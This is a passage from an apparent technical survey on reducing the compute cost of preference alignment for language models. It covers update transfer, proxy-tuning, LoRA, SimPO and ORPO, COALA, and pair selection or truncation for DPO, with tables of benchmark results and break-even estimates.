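Lin and colleagues tested this with five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. Three came from the first stage of pretraining, on general web text, and two from a second stage on higher-quality data. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then applied the resulting updates to the other checkpoints. The table shows the final pretrained checkpoint's GSM8K accuracy after each update was applied, and again after ordinary fine-tuning of the updated model.

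| Source of the update | After adding the update | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 65.5% | 75.5% |
| First stage, step 300,000 | 19.6% | 78.6% |
| First stage, step 600,000 | 17.3% | 78.7% |
| First stage, step 929,000 | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Second stage, step 6,000 | 77.1% | 77.2% |

An update from halfway through the same second stage did at least as well as fine-tuning the final checkpoint directly. Updates from early in the first stage ruined the model. Transfer was also poor between neighbouring checkpoints within the first stage. The checkpoint from step 929,000 reached 39.8% with the best update from another checkpoint and 60.4% with its own fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues conclude that the base model has to be strong enough as well as close enough to the checkpoint that supplied the update. However, hundreds of thousands of training steps separated the neighbouring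 first-stage checkpoints, so distance alone might explain the poor transfer.

Even the ruined models recovered after further fine-tuning, and ended about three points above a model that had never received an update. Lin and colleagues present this as a better and faster starting point. The comparison somewhat favours transfer, because the transferred update already comes from a full run on the same examples. A fairer test would train the ordinary model for twice as long. Still, the faster start saves compute for a developer who already has the old update, and fine-tuning after the transfer is safer than releasing the combined model untested.

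### A small aligned model guiding a large one

Transfer between models of different sizes is impossible in the weights, but the outputs can still be combined if the models share a vocabulary. Liu and colleagues describe two methods of this kind, emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning. The score for each possible next token is

h = h_large + (h_small,aligned − h_small,reference).

The reasoning is the same as for DeRa. The difference between the small models' log-probabilities stands in for r/β, and adding it to the large model's scores approximates the effect of the same preference training on the large model. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that proxy-tuning competes with standard fine-tuning on various benchmarks. But the guidance can only be as good as the small model's judgement, and generating each token requires a pass through all three models.

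Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, observed that the difficulty of producing an aligned answer is concentrated in its first tokens. In their method, weak-to-strong decoding, a small aligned model drafts only the opening, an automatic rule decides when to switch, and the large base model writes the rest. They report that, with a 3-billion-parameter drafter, the method outperformed all the others they compared, with no loss on other tasks. So little guidance may be enough because an opening that politely declines a harmful request makes a refusal the natural continuation. The draft would not help with a long answer that starts well and goes wrong later.

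### When serving cancels the saving

These methods avoid a training run and pay for it with extra computation on every token they generate. The number of tokens at which the two are equal is

T* = (training operations avoided) / (extra operations per generated token).

A DPO run on D tokens uses 8N operations per token, where N is the number of model parameters. DeRa adds one forward pass, or 2N operations, per generated token, so the break-even point is T* = 8ND/2N = 4D tokens. Because N cancels, the break-even of 220 million tokens calculated earlier for Zephyr, which trained on 55 million, would also apply to a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

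Proxy-tuning avoids a run on the large model but needs one on the small model, and it adds two small passes per token. That gives

T* = 8(N_large − N_small)·D / (4·N_small) = 2D·(N_large/N_small − 1).

For weak-to-strong decoding, we assume that the small model drafts the first fifth of each answer and that the large model needs as much arithmetic to process the draft as to generate it. For the last column of the table, we assume that generation uses a GPU a tenth as efficiently as training.

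| Method | Extra operations per token | Break-even by operations | Break-even by GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeRa, 7 billion parameters | 1.4×10^10 | 220 million tokens | 22 million tokens |
| Proxy-tuning, 7 billion guiding 70 billion | 2.8×10^10 | 990 million tokens | 99 million tokens |
| Weak-to-strong decoding, 3 billion guiding 70 billion | 1.2×10^9 on average | 25 billion tokens | 2.5 billion tokens |

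A service that writes 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each generates 50 million tokens a day. It would use up DeRa's saving in about half a day, proxy-tuning's in two days and weak-to-strong decoding's in seven weeks. The saving from weak-to-strong decoding may last longer than that, because a large model can read a draft in one pass but has to write token by token, so letting a small model write the opening could even reduce the GPU time per answer. The small model's weights would still take 6 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 28 for the pair of models that proxy-tuning needs.

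The more compute a training run takes, the more tokens DeRa can generate before its extra pass uses more compute than repeating the run. Repeating DeepScaleR's 3,800 A100-hour run at another regularization strength would take as much compute as DeRa's extra pass on about 57 billion tokens, under the same assumption about efficiency. That is 5.7 million answers of 10,000 tokens each.

Mixing outputs stops saving compute much sooner when the alternative is training-time realignment, which trains a single model to imitate the mixture. Zhu and colleagues' 200 steps processed about 19 million tokens at 10N operations each. DeRa's extra pass uses as many operations after 96 million tokens, and as much GPU time after about 10 million. A developer can therefore use DeRa to find the right strength on a few thousand prompts. For a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer, the developer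 can then train a single model to imitate the mixture if they expect to serve more than about 1,000 answers.

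## Cheaper training steps and smaller preference datasets

The methods in the last section reuse training that someone has already done. A developer with a new preference dataset still has to train, but can use less memory or arithmetic per step, and can train on fewer pairs or shorter answers.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2022, freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction beside each one. A matrix W with m rows and n columns becomes

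W + BA,

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is small, often 16. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, the developer can add BA to W, which leaves a model of the usual size that costs nothing extra to serve.

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original number. Adding adapters to all seven matrices in every layer of Mistral-7B gives about 42 million trainable weights, or 0.6% of the model.

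LoRA cuts memory sharply because AdamW needs about 16 bytes for each weight it trains, while a frozen weight takes only 2. Full DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 gigabytes for the trained model and 14 for the reference. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 14 gigabytes and the adapters 0.7. The reference needs no extra memory, because switching the adapters off turns the trained model back into the reference. The total falls from 126 gigabytes to about 15, a cut of 88%. Neither total includes the memory for activations, which LoRA barely reduces.

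LoRA reduces arithmetic much less. For each weight matrix W, full training does three multiplications of about the same size. The forward pass multiplies W by the layer's input. The backward pass multiplies W by the error signal to carry that signal to earlier layers, and multiplies the error signal by the input to get the gradient of W. LoRA skips only this last multiplication, because the error signal must still pass through the frozen matrices to reach adapters in earlier layers. Training therefore takes 4N operations per token instead of 6N, and DPO with its reference pass takes 6N instead of 8N, a saving of 25%.

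For the Zephyr run, that would reduce 12 GPU-hours to about 9. More usefully, the run could fit on one A100 instead of eight, though it would then take about 9 hours instead of 1.5. Adapters also make short trials easy to pause and resume, because their optimizer state takes up 0.5 GB instead of 84 GB.

Gao and colleagues trained the same two models both ways, using DPO on a selected half of UltraFeedback. The first two columns of results show win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the third shows results on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts.

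| Model and method | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, full training | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 25.4% | 27.4% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, full training | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 21.1% | 18.3% | 22.7% |

LoRA scored lower than full training every time. The gap was within the noise for Mistral but not for Llama's raw win rate. Tuning may explain part of the gap. The full runs used the best of five learning rates, while the LoRA runs reused rates from an earlier search with ordinary DPO. For Llama, the best rate in that search was the highest one tested, so an even higher rate might have done better. The LoRA rates were 8 to 10 times the full-training rates, so a developer who switches to LoRA can't keep the same learning rate.

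The earlier findings about singular values suggest that limiting the rank of updates should do less harm in reinforcement learning than in DPO. Cai and colleagues could compress the reinforcement learning update for each matrix to a single amplified term with almost no loss of accuracy, but they could not do the same with DPO updates. This evidence is indirect, because compressing a finished update is easier than finding a good one while training under a rank limit.

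LoRA can't save much compute in reinforcement learning. Generation took about 5 times as much compute as training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, so cutting training compute by a third would save under 6% of the total. LoRA would, however, greatly reduce the amount of data sent to the generating machines with each weight update, since Mistral's adapters take 84 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the whole model.

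### Storing the reference model's output

The DPO loss uses only two numbers per pair from the reference model, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute these numbers once, save them and remove the model from memory. For Zephyr's 61,000 pairs, the saved numbers take up half a megabyte.

Storing the reference model's log-probabilities before training saves 14 gigabytes of memory in a one-epoch run but no arithmetic, because each pair goes through the reference once either way. Over E epochs, it reduces the operations per token from 8N·E to 6N·E + 2N, a saving of 17% for three epochs. A sweep of 18 one-epoch runs on the same data takes 24% fewer operations, close to the limit of 25%. The stored log-probabilities become invalid when the reference changes, as it does between the stages of sDPO. With LoRA, storing them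 saves no memory, since the reference already shares the trained model's weights, but over many runs it cuts the arithmetic by up to a third, from 6N to 4N operations per token.

### SimPO and ORPO

Some losses do without a reference model altogether. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|)·log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|)·log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens and γ is a target margin. Dividing by length removes the penalty that a long answer would otherwise pay for having more tokens. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the chosen answer's average log-probability must exceed the rejected one's by 0.5 to reach the target, which makes its tokens about 1.65 times as probable. Nothing in the loss holds the model near its starting point, so that job falls to a low learning rate and a short run.

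ORPO combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning:

L_ORPO = −log p_w − λ·log σ( log[ p_w/(1 − p_w) ] − log[ p_l/(1 − p_l) ] ).

Here p_w and p_l are the geometric averages of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected answers. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second term, weighted by λ, falls as the odds of the chosen answer rise relative to those of the rejected one. If p_w is 0.5 and p_l is 0.4, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the second term is 0.51·λ. Since ORPO includes the SFT loss, a developer can apply it directly to a pretrained model and skip the separate SFT stage.

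Both losses take 6N operations per token instead of DPO's 8N, and about 112 gigabytes of memory instead of 126 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Extra tuning can easily cancel this modest saving. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) lists three values of β to try for DPO, and two of β and six of γ for SimPO. Trying every combination takes 12 runs at 6N for SimPO and 3 runs at 8N for DPO, so SimPO uses three times the compute.

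### How reference-free losses compare with DPO

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) compares eight preference losses on three models, all with LoRA and five random seeds. The first three rows of the table show accuracy on preference pairs about mathematics, and the last three show IFEval scores after training on UltraFeedback.

| Test and model | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
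|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics pairs, DeepSeek-R1 8B | 47.0% | 72.4% | 42.5% |
| Mathematics pairs, Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0% | 69.4% | 53.8% |
| Mathematics pairs, Ministral 3 8B | 55.6% | 58.6% | 46.5% |
| IFEval, DeepSeek-R1 8B | 65.1% | 66.5% | 52.6% |
| IFEval, Qwen3.5 9B | 60.6% | 60.9% | 51.2% |
| IFEval, Ministral 3 8B | 71.9% | 73.9% | 49.5% |

On the mathematics pairs, SimPO beat DPO by 25 points with one 8-billion-parameter model and by 3 points with the other. The 3-point gap could be due to chance, because the standard deviation between seeds was 6.2 points for SimPO and 8.8 for DPO.

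The 25-point gap may also be a poor measure of the answers these models write. If the test counts a pair as correct when the trained model's own probabilities favour the chosen answer, SimPO has an advantage because it trains on those probabilities directly. DPO only has to improve on the reference and can almost stop learning from a pair that the model still ranks wrongly. DPO's score of 47.0%, which is worse than guessing, fits that explanation. On IFEval, which checks generated answers, SimPO led by 0.3 to 2.0 points. Dropping the reference therefore did no visible harm, but it didn't bring a large improvement.

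ORPO needs no reference model, but it came last in every row. On IFEval it scored about 9 to 21 points below the SFT checkpoints. It did better in the comparison that Gao and colleagues reprint from Meng and colleagues, where its length-controlled win rate was 14.7% against DPO's 15.1% on Mistral-7B, though only 12.2% against 18.2% on Llama-3-8B. ORPO's main attraction is that it can replace the SFT stage, and a comparison that starts from models already trained with SFT doesn't count that saving.

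Xu and colleagues also derive how the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities grows during training. In their simplified model, which follows one pair at a time, DPO's push on the gap weakens as the gap widens but never reaches zero. The gap therefore grows with the logarithm of training time, and each doubling of the run adds the same amount. SimPO behaves the same way. Label smoothing, which treats each preference label as having a small chance ε of being wrong, makes growth stop at

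Δ* = (1/β)·log( (1 − ε)/ε ).

With β at 0.1 and ε at 0.05, the formula gives a Δ* of about 29, but the gap in a real run levelled off at 832. The formula therefore can't predict the gap's size, although a higher ε did lower the gap, as predicted. SimPO with this smoothing had the highest average IFEval score on all three models, and its lead over plain SimPO was statistically significant on two. Adding the smoothing to DPO lowered the scores by a point on average. The smoothing needs almost no extra computation.

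### COALA: a small trained head on a frozen model

Feng and Pilanci go further than LoRA by leaving the language model unchanged. Their method, COALA, takes the model's last hidden state for each answer (4,096 numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama) and trains a small two-layer network, the head, to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. The head then steers the model as it generates text.

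Training even a two-layer network is normally a non-convex problem, so an optimizer can converge to a poor solution, and the result depends on the learning rate. The difficulty comes from the hidden neurons, which compute max(0, v·x) and switch on for some examples and off for others. With one neuron and two examples, x = 1 and x = −2, any positive v gives outputs of v and 0, and any negative v gives 0 and −2v. These are the only two on-off patterns, and within each one the outputs are linear in v.

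The convex version uses this fact. It fixes a set of on-off patterns in advance and gives each pattern its own weights, with a constraint that keeps the weights consistent with the pattern. If D_i is the diagonal matrix of ones and zeros for pattern i, and X holds the hidden states of all the examples, the problem is to minimise

‖ Σ D_i X (v_i − w_i) − y ‖² + β·Σ( ‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖ ).

The w's let a neuron lower an answer's score as well as raise it, y holds the labels, and β here sets the penalty on large weights. Every local minimum of a convex problem is also a global one, so the solver needs little tuning. Listing every possible pattern is impractical for a large dataset, so COALA samples some of them. A second stage freezes the first layer and fits the second layer by logistic regression, which is also convex.

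The guarantee covers only how well the head fits its training data. The quality of the answers also depends on how much information about preferences the frozen hidden states contain. On UltraFeedback, they seem to contain rather little. The table shows the first-stage head's accuracy at classifying answers, where guessing would get 50%, and the length-controlled win rates after training on that dataset.

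| Model | Head's accuracy | SFT | DPO with LoRA | COALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.6% | 6.2% | 17.7% | 20.8% |
| Dolphin-7B | 62.3% | 14.9% | 26.4% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.7% | 7.4% | 18.9% | 20.6% |

COALA beat DPO on all three models. The win rates come from a custom version of AlpacaEval that leaves out ties, so they can't be compared with other papers' figures. Llama's win rate nearly tripled, which is surprising for a head with 58% accuracy. COALA also samples its answers differently, and running the same sampler with a random head would show how much of the gain comes from preferences.

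The DPO baseline also looks weak. Its listed learning rate, 2×10⁻⁴, is 20 to 25 times what Gao and colleagues chose for LoRA runs on the same dataset with similar Llama and Mistral models. DPO on UltraFeedback also lowered MT-Bench scores from those of the SFT checkpoints, from 3.6 to 1.9 for Mistral and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Llama, whereas a well-tuned run normally raises them. The Arena-Hard results provide almost no evidence because they are based on about twenty questions. SimPO's 17.65%, for example, matches 3 wins out of 17.

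COALA's advantage is clearer in human judgements. Feng and Pilanci asked 107 people to choose among answers from four versions of the Llama model. On educational questions, they picked COALA's answer 39.1% of the time and DPO's 28.8%. For film reviews, the figures were 42.7% and 24.8%. There were only 25 questions of each kind, and the results again depend on how the DPO baseline was tuned.

COALA trained on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, while DPO with LoRA used a 40-gigabyte A100. Feng and Pilanci describe COALA's training as much faster but report operation counts instead of hours. By their count, COALA used 17.6% as many operations as DPO for the Llama model. This ratio is hard to trust because, in the same measurements, ORPO used 20% more operations than DPO even though ORPO skips the reference pass, and because DPO's reported total of about 10¹⁶ operations would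 cover fewer than four tokens per training pair. By the counting rule, extracting the hidden states takes one forward pass, or 2N operations per token, which is a third of the 6N that DPO with LoRA needs.

COALA offsets some of that saving by using more compute to generate text. At every fifth token, it scores five candidates for the next token by running the frozen model on each. This adds up to 2N operations per generated token, about as much as DeRa adds. On a dataset of Zephyr's size, the extra passes use up the training saving after about 110 million generated tokens. COALA therefore suits a school or small company that wants short, private conversations on one machine better than it suits a busy service.

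### Dropping the hardest pairs

A developer can also train on fewer pairs. Gao and colleagues found that models learn to rank preference pairs in a consistent order, even across different training subsets and models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their method, Selective DPO, drops the pairs that models learn last:

1. Split the dataset randomly into two halves and train a DPO model on each. Do this three times, which gives six models.
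2. Compute each pair's DPO loss under the three models that did not train on it, and average the results.
3. Keep the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, and train the final model on them from easiest to hardest.

On Mistral-7B, Selective DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.1%, against 15.1% for DPO on the whole dataset. This comparison overstates the gain because the 15.1% comes from Meng and colleagues, who trained their own SFT checkpoint. Selective DPO started from Hugging Face's checkpoint, and Zhou and colleagues' ordinary DPO runs from that checkpoint averaged 20.6%. Measured against those runs, the gain is 6.5 points, close to the 6.7 points on Llama-3-8B, where both methods used the same checkpoint.

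Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. With Qwen2.5 models on a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. They doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, since reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. But that test can't rule out label noise, because if half of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would introduce as many errors as it fixed.

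The hard pairs also contained much of the mathematics. Mistral's GSM8K score fell to 30.4% after ordinary DPO and to 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues say that many of the lost points came from correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

Selective DPO improves the model but doesn't save compute in a single run, because the whole process takes as much compute as 4.25 full runs. Training six models on half the data each takes the equivalent of three full runs. Scoring every pair with three models takes another 6N operations per token, or three quarters of a run, and the final training takes half a run.

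Reusing the ranking can make selection save compute overall. Selection takes the compute of 3.75 full runs once and then saves half a run each time, so it breaks even during the eighth run. A sweep of 16 configurations would take the compute of 11.75 full runs instead of 16. Ranking the pairs with a 3-billion-parameter model for use on a 7-billion-parameter one moves the break-even point to the fourth run, though Gao and colleagues found that a smaller model's ranking worked slightly less well. Using two models instead of six would move it to the third run, also with some loss of quality.

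### Training on hard pairs with a different loss

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue against discarding hard pairs in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They measure difficulty by the gap between GPT-4's ratings of the two answers. The ratings come with the dataset, so this measure takes no compute. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a gap below one point.

They agree that such pairs are bad training data for DPO. Models trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs with a small gap did worse than those trained on 5,000 with a large one. One likely reason is that the two answers are so similar that lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one. The chosen answer may still be a good example to imitate, so their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the easier pairs first and then applies the ordinary SFT loss to the chosen answers in the 7,387 hardest pairs. The table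 shows results for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Method | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO, 7,387 hard pairs | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| MixDPO, 18,653 hard pairs | 6.5% | 25.5% | not given |
| MixDPO, 30,653 hard pairs | 3.8% | 2.6% | not given |

MixDPO scored 5 points higher than DPO on length-controlled win rate but nearly 4 points lower on Arena-Hard. It worked only when the hard group was small. When that group held half the dataset, the model was no better than the SFT checkpoint, which scored 3.7%.

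The table also makes the benefit of dropping hard pairs, as Selective DPO does, less certain than the original results suggest. Pang and colleagues used the difficulty scores that Gao and colleagues released, and found a large gain in the raw win rate but none after length control. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. On Mistral-7B, Selective DPO's length-controlled win rate was again slightly below DPO's, at 3.9% against 5.1%. A different judge and different tuning may explain some of the disagreement with the original results.

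It is also unclear whether the hard pairs themselves helped MixDPO. A short SFT stage at the end could improve the length-controlled win rate by making answers shorter, whichever examples it used. Repeating that stage with the chosen answers from easy pairs would show whether the hard pairs mattered. The method saves about 7% of the compute because SFT processes only one answer per pair and needs no reference model.

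### Selecting clear pairs with the reference model

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, propose a selection rule that needs no extra training. It keeps a pair if

| log π_ref(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π_ref(y_l|x)/|y_l| | ≥ δ.

The outer bars denote absolute value, so the rule ignores which answer the reference model scores higher. With δ = 1, it keeps pairs in which one answer's tokens are on average at least 2.7 times as probable as the other's. In UltraFeedback, these pairs also tend to have larger gaps in GPT-4's ratings, even when the reference model scores the wrong answer higher.

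DPO needs these log-probabilities anyway, so a developer can run the reference model over the whole dataset, store the results, and train only on the pairs that pass. If the rule keeps 48% of the pairs, the compute per token of the original dataset is 2N + 0.48 × 6N, or 4.9N, which is 39% less than ordinary DPO. If it keeps 31%, the saving is 52%.

On MT-Bench, Mistral-7B scored 6.96 with all the pairs, 7.13 with 70% of them and 6.99 with 21%. One Llama model improved by 0.40 with 31% of the pairs, and the other by 0.11 with 48%. Most of these gains are small for a benchmark with 80 questions, but subsets that merely match the full dataset's scores still save compute. Diwan and colleagues did not compare their subsets with random ones of the same size. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, a random 40% of UltraFeedback gave a length-controlled win rate of 14.6% on AlpacaEval, against 17.3% for the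 full dataset, so random selection probably does lower performance on that benchmark. MT-Bench may be too coarse to show such a loss.

The two selection methods also had opposite effects on mathematics. Selective DPO lowered Mistral's GSM8K score, while Diwan and colleagues saw their largest gains on MT-Bench's coding, mathematics and reasoning questions. Developers should therefore test the skills they need after any selection, regardless of the average score.

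### Cutting answers short

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) shorten pairs instead of dropping them. They cut both answers in a pair to the same fraction of their length and train on the openings. The table shows reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, and the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO.

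| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, RLHFlow pairs | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| Reward model, Skywork pairs | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| DPO, Skywork pairs | 24.9% | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 21.1% |

The jump from 66.0% to 72.2% occurred on only one of the three datasets, RLHFlow. It came entirely from RewardBench's reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while accuracy on ordinary chat and safety questions fell slightly. The reward model seems to have learned something misleading about reasoning from the full RLHFlow answers. On the other two datasets, training on half-length answers worked about as well as training on full ones.

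DPO with half-length answers kept the whole gain over the starting model, which scored 21.5%, but quarter-length answers eliminated it. The gain was only 3.5 points, so the experiment can't detect small losses.

Qi and colleagues give a reason why openings matter so much. They compared a DPO model with its reference at each token and found that the two differed most at the start of an answer and much less later on, because both continue a given opening in similar ways. The effect also holds for human-written text. Reward models trained on human-written answers scored 70.1% with full answers and 70.6% with half.

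Halving the length of the answers reduces compute by less than half because the model still has to process the prompt. In the Zephyr example, the tokens per pair fall by 33%, from 896 to 598. The reduction would be closer to half for long reasoning traces, but they are the worst candidates for cutting because two solutions can begin identically and differ only in a mistake near the end, which the cut would remove. Qi and colleagues also warn that training on openings may improve benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people want. For instance, a model could learn to begin a refusal without learning to avoid harmful details later in an answer.

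Selecting individual tokens doesn't save as much compute as selecting whole preference pairs. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, trains on the 40% of tokens where the model most needs to move toward a stronger reference. (This method is also called Selective-DPO but is unrelated to Gao and colleagues' method.) Both models still process every token to compute the scores, and the backward pass still runs through the earlier tokens. The best results also used a much larger reference. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 10-billion-parameter reference, each token takes nearly six times as many operations as in ordinary DPO.

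### Combining the savings

The table compares these methods for a 7-billion-parameter model on Zephyr's data. Operation counts are relative to one full DPO run, and memory figures exclude activations.

| Method | Operations per run | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full DPO | 100% | 126 GB |
| Stored reference output, one run | 100% | 112 GB |
| Stored reference output, 18 runs | 76% | 112 GB |
| SimPO or ORPO | 75% | 112 GB |
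| DPO with LoRA | 75% | 15 GB |
| SimPO with LoRA | 50% | 15 GB |
| Half-length answers | 67% | 126 GB |
| Clearest 48% of pairs | 61% | 112 GB |
| Selective DPO, one run | 425% | 126 GB |
| Selective DPO, 16 runs | 73% | 126 GB |
| COALA | 25%, plus serving | 14 GB |

The savings from several of these methods multiply when combined. DPO with LoRA on the first half of the answers in the clearest 48% of pairs would take about 33% of the operations of the full run, or 4 GPU-hours instead of 12. The quality losses may also add up, and a model trained on half-length answers might need a different clarity threshold. The combination would need its own learning-rate search, but every run in that search can reuse the stored reference output. Five such runs would take about as many operations as one ordinary DPO run.
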